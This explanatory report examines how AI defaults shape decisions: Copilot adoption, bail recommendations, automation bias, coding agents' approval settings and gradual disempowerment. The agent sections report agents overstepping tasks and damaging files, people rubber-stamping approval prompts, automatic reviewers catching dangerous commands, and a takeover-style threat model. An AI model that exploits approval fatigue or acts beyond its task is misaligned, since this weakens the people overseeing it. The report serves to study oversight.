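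Besides leaving a setting on, an employer can train people to use the tool, have managers use it openly, set targets or require people to use it. In the 66-firm trial, where someone worked explained 25.6% of the variation in individual use, more than anything else the researchers measured. Workers' earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 11.8%. On average, workers used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. Use also varied widely between firms in the same industry.

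Every firm had made the same product available, so availability can't explain that gap. Dillon and colleagues suggest training and management practices as the cause, but they had no data on either. A firm that trains its staff well may also have more work that suits the tool. The low-use firms may have given people only a licence. That is a guess, but if it is right, those firms are the best guide to what a default achieves on its own.

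The effect of training is hard to isolate in the government trials too. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, by Arzilli, Lynch and Page, covers the Department for Work and Pensions, where training varied and users often taught themselves or learned from colleagues. Users still saved an estimated 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. In an office where few people have started using Copilot, users have fewer colleagues to learn from.

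Colleagues' use of AI can also make it feel like a safer choice. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked people in Britain to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who could consult either a senior analyst or an AI tool. Participants learned what others at the firm usually did, and then that the client had disliked the finished report. They regretted consulting the AI more than consulting the analyst, but the difference was smaller when others at the firm usually used AI. Whether they had observed colleagues or a manager made no significant difference.

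The study measured regret in a story, and its participants did not make the choice themselves. But its result fits what Yu and colleagues' interviewees said about blame. A worker who uses AI where that isn't customary has to answer alone for the result. A default might reduce that worry by making the tool look approved, and a manager who visibly uses the tool probably reduces the worry more.

The Pentagon told everyone to use GenAI.mil, and after six months about 43% of the people with access had used it. In the 66-firm trial, 90% of workers tried Copilot, but they had been recruited for a study, whereas the Pentagon's figure covers everyone from analysts to mechanics.

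Microsoft claims that its customers now reach "high usage" of Copilot in days rather than months. It defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a given month, so using Copilot once a month is enough to count. Customers that pay for each seat also have good reason to give seats to people who want them. Large rollouts will be a better test. NHS England, for example, is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff, most of whom presumably took no part in the earlier trial.

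### From availability to regular use, for 1,000 employees

These figures combine into a rough funnel. Suppose an update gives an office of 1,000 employees an AI assistant. "Regular use" here means using it in a typical week once the novelty has worn off.

| Stage | Employees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is on | 1,000 | Assumes the administrator leaves the vendor's default alone |
| They leave it on | 990 | 1% of Firefox users turned AI off completely; assumes office workers do the same |
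| They try it within six months | 891 | 90% of workers with access did so in Dillon and colleagues' trial |
| They use it in the busiest early week | 545 | 55% in the same trial |
| They use it in a typical week months later | 366 | 37% in the same trial |

Ten employees refuse the assistant, and another 624 leave it on but don't use it in a typical week. Most of the 624 have tried it at some point. The group changes from week to week, since the median worker in the trial used Copilot in about two weeks out of five.

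The last three rows assume that people who received the assistant through an update use it as much as people whom their firm recruited for a trial. That probably overstates use. But newer, better models and the habit many people have since formed of using chatbots at home push use up. The choice of firm matters more than any of these factors. At the lowest firm average in the trial, about 62 of the 990 would use the assistant in a typical week, and at the highest, about 743 would.

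The funnel only describes features that people have to open themselves. If the same office also set AI summaries to start automatically in every online meeting, the software would summarise the meetings of nearly everyone, including the 99 people who left the assistant on but never tried it.

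## What changes when an AI recommendation is where a decision starts?

People can ignore an assistant in a toolbar, but they have to respond in some way to a recommendation that is already on the screen when they open a case. In the benefits office with pre-filled case files, a caseworker can agree with one click but may have to give a written reason for disagreeing. If the decision turns out badly, a caseworker who agreed can blame the software, but one who disagreed has to answer for it alone.

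In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess model how a judge or doctor may treat an algorithm's recommendation as a "default action" and be reluctant to depart from it, whatever they think of the evidence. This reluctance is hard to measure because a recommendation usually contains information too. A doctor who changes a diagnosis after seeing the AI's may have learned something from it or may be avoiding the trouble of disagreeing with it. To separate the two, researchers need a case in which people received a recommendation but no new information.

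### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found an example in Kentucky's courts. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court officer described the case to a judge by phone, and the judge took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail before trial. Albright calls the decision lenient if the judge required no money.

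The officer also calculated a score for the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. The tool was a checklist of 12 questions, far simpler than a modern AI model. For example, a pending case added seven points and a previous felony conviction added one, according to McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*. Judges heard only whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24).

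On June 8, 2011, a new state law began recommending lenient bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk". The cut-off for recommending leniency, 14 points, was a political choice. About 90% of cases fell below it, although judges had been lenient in only 32% of cases. A cut-off that matched their existing habits would have been 4 points.

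Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, leaving out offences for which the same law told police to stop making arrests. Before the law took effect, judges made lenient decisions in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some of the rise could have come from judges who were hearing the prediction for the first time.

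To remove that part, Albright compared defendants on either side of two boundaries in the score.

| Boundary | What differs across it | Gap in lenient decisions before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14 points | The risk label and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| 5 and 6 points | The risk label only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

Defendants with 13 and 14 points have similar predicted risks. Before the law took effect, judges treated them differently because of the label and because more of those with 14 points had felony records. The gap in treatment grew by 6.2 percentage points when the law introduced the recommendation.

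The other boundary shows how much of this growth could come from judges paying more attention to labels. Defendants on both sides of that boundary got the same recommendation, and the gap between them before the law was already 80% of the gap after it. Albright concluded that judges had been using the labels in about 80% of cases before the law. After correcting for the remaining 20%, the effect of the recommendation alone is 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges were lenient in 16% of cases with 14 points, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%.

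A separate check covered people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk points. A judge hardly needs a tool to see that these people are low-risk, yet lenient decisions for them also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. The study's main weakness is that it has less than three months of data from before the law, which makes the earlier gaps imprecise.

### Following advice that contains no news

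Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime has made a visible mistake. A judge who keeps a harmless person in jail has probably made a mistake too, but nobody can prove it. In Albright's model, a judge is lenient if

P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct ≤ P(detention) × cost of detention

The costs are those the judge expects to bear, mostly damage to their reputation. P(misconduct) is the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or be arrested again. P(detention) is the chance that a defendant assigned money bail will stay in jail.

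Suppose a judge puts the chance of misconduct at 20% and the resulting harm to the judge's reputation at 8, for an expected harm of 1.6. Requiring money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, a harm of 2, for an expected harm of 1. The judge therefore requires money bail. If the legislature then recommends leniency and the judge expects it to take half the blame for misconduct, the reputational harm falls to 4 and the expected harm to 0.8. The judge now releases the defendant without money bail, although the predicted chance of misconduct is still 20%.

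The results fit this model better than one in which recommendations only convey predictions, because under that model, judges who already knew the risk level should not have changed their decisions. But Albright did not measure blame, and the recommendation also expressed what lawmakers wanted. Some judges may have followed it out of respect for the legislature, or because they disliked having to give a reason for departing from it.

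Interviews provide some support for the idea that judges use these tools as cover. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts and found that they cited risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions when they were under pressure. Some seem to have used the score to defend a decision they preferred for other reasons, not simply as a starting point.

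### Why most recommendations in Kentucky still failed

Kentucky law made release without money bail the recommended "presumptive default" for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but judges overruled it more often than they followed it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median judge released only 37% of these defendants without money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by only four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform.

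This is compatible with Albright's result, because a default can change many decisions even if people reject it most of the time. By Albright's overall estimate, judges were lenient with about 310 of every 1,000 low- and moderate-risk defendants before the law and 460 after it. That is a rise of about half, but judges would still have overruled the recommendation for the other 540.

The two studies also measure different outcomes. Albright counted decisions not to require money bail, while the other study's four-percentage-point rise was in defendants released from jail. Many defendants would have paid bail and gone home anyway, so waiving it saves them money but doesn't increase the number released.

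The later decline suggests that the effect of a recommendation can wear off. Esthappan, citing earlier work by Stevenson, links the decline to waning official support for the tool. A recommendation can also fail from the start. After Virginia introduced a risk tool that recommended alternatives to prison or jail for some non-violent offenders, the share who received them went from 34% to 33%. Stevenson and Doleac point out that judges in both states depend on voters or legislators to keep their posts. A recommendation may offer too little protection to a judge who expects to lose an election over one bad release.

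### Whether overruling the algorithm improves decisions

The best evidence largely counts against reading Kentucky's overrides as good judgement and its compliance as weakness. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled 18% of recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

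To test how good these decisions were, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same level of leniency. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Because the release rate is the same, a judge does worse in this comparison only by choosing the wrong people to release, not by being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm.

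Nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the outcomes of their cases were close to what would happen if that whole group were released. The researchers extrapolated from these judges to estimate how detained people would have behaved.

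They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion. On average, discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm apparently made better use of information that it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to start detaining low-risk people after hearing about an unrelated defendant arrested for a violent crime while on release.

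For most judges in that city, following the algorithm more closely would have reduced misconduct. The rate at which judges override the tool is therefore not evidence of whether they rely on it too much or oversee it carefully. A court could let only skilled judges overrule the tool, but Angelova and colleagues' estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the skilled ones reliably.

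Their figures also complicate the liability explanation. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain takes a large personal risk, yet these judges did so more than half the time. The recommendation may still have had some influence, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. But the risk score changed at the same point, so this drop combines the effects of the recommendation and the prediction.

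### Automation bias in medical AI

Research on current AI more often concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias can lead people to adopt a wrong answer or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's predictions. The AI improved their performance overall, but the researchers found that it also led experts to change correct answers to wrong ones, at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%.

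Rosbach and colleagues also examined anchoring, in which a person gives too much weight to a number they have seen. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice runs from 0, ignoring it, to 1, adopting it completely. A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI prediction of 60% and settles on 50% gives the AI a weight of 0.5. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues review, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, and in one study family doctors moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's assessment of cancer risk. In the pathology experiment, experts gave the AI's prediction nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. Time pressure made the errors caused by automation bias larger, but did not make the bias more frequent. More experienced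 pathologists relied on the AI less.

Everyone in this experiment worked alone first and with the AI second, so the experiment can't show whether the order matters. Participants had also probably forgotten many of their first estimates during the two-week gap. A doctor whose own answer is still on the screen might defend it more firmly.

Another approach is to remove the recommendation when it is likely to mislead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which hospital clinicians handled three cases without AI and six with it. They were randomly assigned to see either all the AI's predictions or only the accurate ones, with the message "the model defers to you" replacing the inaccurate ones. Withholding the inaccurate predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but it increased false negatives, in which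 a clinician misses a condition that is present. Perhaps some clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A working hospital would also have to guess which predictions were inaccurate.

### Showing the AI's answer before or after the doctor's

One trial varied whether doctors saw an AI's answer before or after giving their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, recruited 70 American doctors in the winter of 2024–25 and gave them an hour to diagnose up to six written cases based on real patients. One group saw the answer from a customised version of GPT-4 first. The other group answered first, using ordinary reference works, then saw the AI's answer and decided whether to revise their own. The software could also show either group a comparison of the two answers.

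| | AI's answer first | Doctor's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Would use the tool in their daily job | 96% | 95% |
| Had no further conversation with the AI | 11% | 33% |

The doctors who had to answer first scored 75% before they saw the AI's answer, so both arrangements improved scores. The three-point difference between the two was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. On the most practical questions, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

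Starting from the AI's answer can still be risky when that answer is wrong, and average scores can hide those cases. The AI scored 87% on average by itself, so doctors who relied on it would usually have done well. Everett and colleagues suspect that doctors find an AI's view more persuasive when it comes first, but they did not deliberately include wrong answers to test this. Among the doctors who answered first, practical scores rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's answer and fell in 8%.

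The order also affected the AI. Doctors in the second group pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and those answers influenced the AI even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 cases from this group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. The figure was only 3% when the AI had not seen a doctor's answer. These doctors got a less independent second opinion, which may explain part of their lower score. Software could avoid this by sending the AI only the case and keeping the doctor's answer separate until the doctor and the AI have both finished.

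### Drafted replies to patients

Drafting tools give clinicians a text to start from. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 messages that 100 clinicians in 14 specialties sent to patients over 16 weeks in a Dutch-speaking setting. The clinicians could start from the AI's draft or a blank reply, and chose the draft 58% of the time. But only 43% of the replies that began with a draft, or about a quarter of all replies, used more than a tenth of its text. In one example, the draft told a patient with norovirus to send a stool sample after three weeks. The clinician advised four weeks, added some sympathy and explained what would happen if the result was high.

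This is far from automatic acceptance, and it seems fairly typical. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that use in real clinics was low and nearly all drafts needed edits. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time.

Clinicians who edit a draft heavily can still miss its errors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and found that documentation improved while factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. Like the agents at Alibaba, the Dutch clinicians could easily start without the AI's text, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what would happen if the draft already filled the reply box.

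### Writing suggestions and search summaries

In experiments on writing, people often keep much of what an AI suggests. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short personal texts with AI suggestions, on subjects such as a favourite food. Some first saw a chart of the values the AI supposedly held on questions such as religion and trust. Seeing the chart reduced the share of the text that came from the AI by 20% on average. Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so the chart may have worked mainly by making people more careful.

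All the participants received suggestions, so Gao and colleagues did not test the default itself. Their result still suggests that an institution can reduce reliance without switching a feature off. But a notice that people see once in an experiment might have less effect after they have seen it every day for a year.

An experiment on search came closer to varying a default. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) randomly assigned about 2,000 people to see mock search results on a public issue with an AI summary at the top of the page, a summary in the middle, or no summary. The summaries, which emphasised either benefits or harms, shifted people's attitudes, intentions and support for policies, even when placed in the middle of the page. People who knew little about the topic or trusted AI more were especially susceptible. This is good evidence that unrequested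 AI output can influence opinions, but the experiment did not measure how often people accepted false statements.

Outside the laboratory, few people check where a summary comes from. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summaries in about 1% of visits. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a Pew analysis in which people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google may show them for questions that need less reading anyway. *The Rise of AI Search* also describes a large experiment in which adding references made people trust AI search results more, even when the references were wrong or invented.

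### What it costs to require a first judgement

An institution can change where a decision starts by hiding the AI's answer until the worker has recorded their own. Gao and colleagues list this and delaying the recommendation among several ways to reduce over-reliance. They note that explanations alone have not worked well in earlier research and can increase trust in wrong answers. People seem to need a reason to think through the problem themselves.

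In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors assigned to answer before the AI took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could have been due to chance. Six of them did not follow the procedure; some pasted in the case without their own answer. When the researchers excluded these six, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. An extra 92 seconds per case would add about an hour to the day of a worker who handles 40 cases of this length.

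Doctors liked both versions of the tool, but they were volunteers who each spent only an hour on it. Staff who have to write down a view hundreds of times a week may object more, or type anything to unlock the recommendation. The six who departed from the procedure did so even with a researcher present.

Whether it is worth the time to have workers answer before they see the AI's answer depends on how many errors this prevents. The error figures in this example are invented, and the trial does not supply real ones. Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong in 100 of them, and workers who see its answer first catch 30 of these errors. If workers who answered first caught 50, the office would avoid 20 wrong decisions. But workers who have committed themselves to an answer may also reject more good advice. If they wrongly overruled the AI in 10 more cases, the office would make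 10 fewer wrong decisions overall, for about 26 hours of work. That might be worthwhile for disability benefits but not for parking permits. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that the number of wrong overrides could be large.

Recording workers' own answers before they see the AI's recommendation also lets an institution measure its reliance on AI. If every file opens with the recommendation, a manager who sees 95% agreement cannot tell whether staff thought about each case or simply accepted the AI's answer, and staff may gradually lose the skill to judge cases themselves. With both answers on file, the manager can count how often workers changed their minds and, once the outcomes are known, how often they were right to. An office could get much of this information with far less work by requiring a first judgement in a random sample of cases.

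## How much do AI agents do without asking, and who chose that setting?

A person still has to accept a pre-filled recommendation, but an AI agent can take the next step itself. In the benefits office, an agent might read a claimant's file, draft a letter, send it, change the payment record and order the payment. The approval setting determines which of these steps a caseworker must approve first.

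A mistake does more harm at some steps than at others. A caseworker can delete a bad draft, but can't recall a letter the claimant has already read. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists actions that may need extra review: sending messages, editing or deleting records, changing access settings, making purchases and sharing sensitive information.

ChatGPT's settings for connected apps, such as a user's email, cover the usual range of permissions. With "Always ask", the agent needs permission even to read. "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but not change anything, and "Allow low-risk actions" lets it make minor changes too. With "Allow all actions", the user finds out afterwards what the agent did. Several vendors now offer automatic review, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions in the user's place.

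A sandbox is a separate control. It limits which files and websites an agent can reach, whether or not anyone has approved the action.

### What agents do if nobody changes the setting

The table shows the starting settings of several coding and office agents. It draws on OpenAI's page about connected apps, Anthropic's guides to its coding agent Claude Code and its office agent Claude Cowork, and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, which covers the code editor VS Code. The entry for OpenAI's coding agent Codex comes from OpenAI's Chinese-language guide *权限* ("permissions"). These pages date from September to November 2026. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* is from June, so the setting it describes may have changed.

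| Agent | What it does without asking | What happens with other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most actions | A second AI model blocks those it judges risky |
| Claude Cowork, Team plans | Most actions, as a new default rolls out | Automatic review, as in Claude Code |
| Claude Cowork, Enterprise plans | Very little, except in the Chrome side panel | The user approves each action |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Common read-only commands | The user approves them |
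| Codex, and ChatGPT on the desktop | Edits files in the current workspace and runs routine commands | The user approves internet use and anything outside the workspace |
| ChatGPT with connected apps | Low-risk actions | The user confirms them, or ChatGPT refuses |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | Steps that Microsoft does not treat as sensitive | The user approves sending an email or posting in Teams |

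The vendors offer similar options but set different defaults. Microsoft and OpenAI both have an automatic reviewer for their coding agents that users must select, whereas Anthropic has made it the default.

In March 2026, Claude Code's default setting required the user to approve every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this "a safe default" and introduced an alternative, "auto mode", which reviews actions automatically. An administrator had to approve auto mode before a team could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans. By late November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. The configuration files still use the name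 "default" for the mode in which the user approves each action.

Anthropic made an exception for organisations that have set up Claude Code to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Their sessions start with manual approval. Users who had already picked a mode kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Administrators can set another default for their organisation or turn auto mode off, and users can switch between the modes that remain.

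Sometimes a less obvious choice determines the approval setting. In VS Code, a programmer can have an agent work in a separate copy of the code, called a worktree, and those sessions always run every action without confirmation. For Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, Microsoft (2026) described a switch, still in development in September, that lets the person building an agent require human approval for a particular tool, such as one that processes payments. If the builder leaves the switch off, people who use the agent won't have that safeguard.

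Administrators have gained some control over these choices. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced in June that administrators could stop programmers from skipping approval prompts altogether. But when GitHub gave administrators a policy to turn agent mode on or off, it preset the policy to "Enabled", because every user already had agent mode and GitHub wanted to avoid disruption.

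### How approval becomes a habit

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. A better test is whether users stop dangerous commands.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never have run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

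The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed only six that a tester had caught, so requiring the testers' approval as well would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. But people might pay more attention if the reviewer sent them only a few doubtful cases.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because auto mode lets its agent work longer without stopping. The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were the same throughout. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

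Programmers describe similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

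People pay some attention to risk. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 62% said they would never let an agent see sensitive data. These answers are self-reported, though, and the testers' results suggest that people may overestimate how careful they are.

Approval prompts can make an agent's actions hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. In 105 of them, the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had given too little information. A prompt typically shows the command awaiting approval but not which files it will change, so even a careful user may be unable to tell whether to approve it.

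Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates measure somewhat different things, since rejecting a plan often means asking for changes. But people seem to engage more when asked what the agent should do than when asked to approve a long series of single commands.

Frequent prompts also lead people to abandon the default that produces them. Asking was still the default in Claude Code when many users opted out of it. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A far larger share of users changed this default than changed Firefox's AI settings. People can ignore a browser setting for years, but each approval prompt interrupts them and reminds them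 that another setting would be quicker. A default that lets the agent act produces few such reminders, so people are probably less likely to change it.

### Interrupting the agent instead of approving each step

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that users move from approving an agent's actions in advance to watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong, so they may still be supervising it after they stop approving every action. In its data on Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

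This is plausible for programmers, who can test code before they release it. Salerno and colleagues found that 69% of respondents interrupted, redirected or stopped agents mid-task, and 52% checked the result at the end.

However, the interruption rate is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People can be good at steering an agent towards what they want and still miss a harmful action. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the shift may be people changing a setting they had never liked.

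Interrupting also works only if there is time to do it. A caseworker who watches an agent prepare a letter can stop the agent before it sends the letter, but one who checks at the end of the day may find it already sent. On Anthropic's service for software developers, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, but nearly half of those actions concerned software engineering. The irreversible share could be higher in an office that mainly sends decisions to the public.

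The agent can also stop to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But according to Anthropic's guide, auto mode also encourages the agent to keep going without stopping to ask, so the new default may reduce these questions as well as permission prompts.

Letting people write rules in advance has not solved the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some decided on each action themselves, some had an AI model review the actions, and others wrote their own rules about consequences. The rules stopped fewer cases of the agent overstepping its task than either alternative. For most rules, participants chose "ask", which meant they had to decide later, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too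 far.

### Whether people choose to delegate at all

People are more reluctant to let AI act for them than to ask it for advice. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people in the US and UK three AI advisors' answers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Participants then chose which advisor, if any, they would use for new tasks. They rejected all three 12% of the time when the AI would only give advice, and 38% of the time when it would act for them. The tasks were hypothetical and personal, so the percentages may not apply to office work.

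*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a negotiation experiment in which 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Players had different private values for the colours, so a trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played one game with each of three kinds of AI help: an Advisor that suggested a move, a Coach that commented on the player's own move, and a Delegate that made the move itself. On every turn, players could also ignore the AI and act alone.

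Afterwards, 44% of players preferred the Advisor and 19% preferred the Delegate. Yet groups' total gains rose significantly only when they had access to the Delegate. The Advisor, Coach and Delegate all used the same AI model, which played this game better than people did. With the Advisor and Coach, players often changed, overrode or ignored the model's proposals, and so lost some of the benefit.

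In this game, keeping control cost people money. That is a poor argument for delegating benefit decisions, where nobody has a reliable score for each outcome and the AI may be worse than the caseworker. But the experiment does show that people sometimes want control for reasons other than getting better results.

Neither experiment tested what happens when delegation is the default. Participants had to choose whether to use the AI, whereas an employee whose agent starts in automatic mode has to notice the setting and change it to avoid delegating. Some people who would decline to delegate if asked might therefore delegate without deciding to.

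### Agents that follow defaults and set them

Agents also encounter defaults in their own work. An agent that orders supplies or books travel will find boxes already ticked on the websites it uses. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), which tests defaults on agents that operate screens, points out that defaults are a routine part of online design, unlike deliberate attacks on an agent.

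*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) found that language models responded very strongly to nudges in a game that researchers had earlier used with people. The player picks one of several baskets of prizes and can pay points to reveal what is inside. In half the games, the software first offers a preset basket, which the player can accept or decline. Accepting is often sensible because the preset basket holds the most prizes overall, but another basket can be better because some prizes are worth more than others.

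A tendency to accept defaults could matter more in agents than in people. Among 1,000 employees booking their own travel, some will notice a pre-ticked box for insurance they don't want and untick it. If all 1,000 use the same agent and it leaves the box ticked, the employer pays for the insurance every time.

An agent can also set a default for the institution it works for. Suppose a city's parks department asks a coding agent to build a booking page and doesn't say which payment service to use, so the agent has to pick one. If the page works, the finance office connects its accounts to that service and staff learn to issue refunds through it. When the department later asks for a second page, the agent finds the service already in the code and uses it again. The city now has a standard supplier that nobody there compared with any other. The basket experiment can't show how often this happens,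 because its players chose from a fixed list.

Approval prompts would do little to prevent it, because the employee would be deciding whether to install a piece of software, not whether the city wants a long relationship with that supplier. A plan that named the payment service before work began would give the department a better chance to object.

One programmer's decision about what an agent may do can then become the starting point for others who copy the agent's settings. Programmers often give agents "skills", files of written instructions for a kind of task. Research that Salerno and colleagues cite found that people commonly copy these files from one another and adapt the working instructions, but leave the limits on the agent's behaviour largely unchanged.

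Past approvals can become defaults too. In VS Code, choosing "Always Allow" for a command, website or file saves that permission for future sessions. Researchers have also built systems that use a person's earlier decisions to predict what they would permit. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because the person may have been tired of the prompts.

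## Could defaults speed the gradual loss of human control over institutions?

A meeting summary that starts automatically, or an agent that sends a routine letter, takes very little control away from anyone. The worry about gradual disempowerment is that many such changes could add up until people have lost most of their influence over institutions. Defaults could contribute to this, but it is harder to say whether they would change the outcome or only when it happens.

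### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, it argues, is that these systems have always needed people. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs police, who can refuse an order. Ideas have spread only through human minds, so a culture that ruined its members tended to disappear with them.

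AI could weaken institutions' need for people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most work more cheaply, firms will have less reason to pay people, and people will have less to spend. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits will have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

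Humans can lose control of institutions without anyone intending it, because each replacement of people with AI can make sense to the institution making it. A company that insists on human checks may lose business to a rival that drops them, and a government may fear falling behind another. People also prepare for the change in ways that speed it up. Once a firm expects AI to take over a kind of work, it has little reason to train people for that work. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment".

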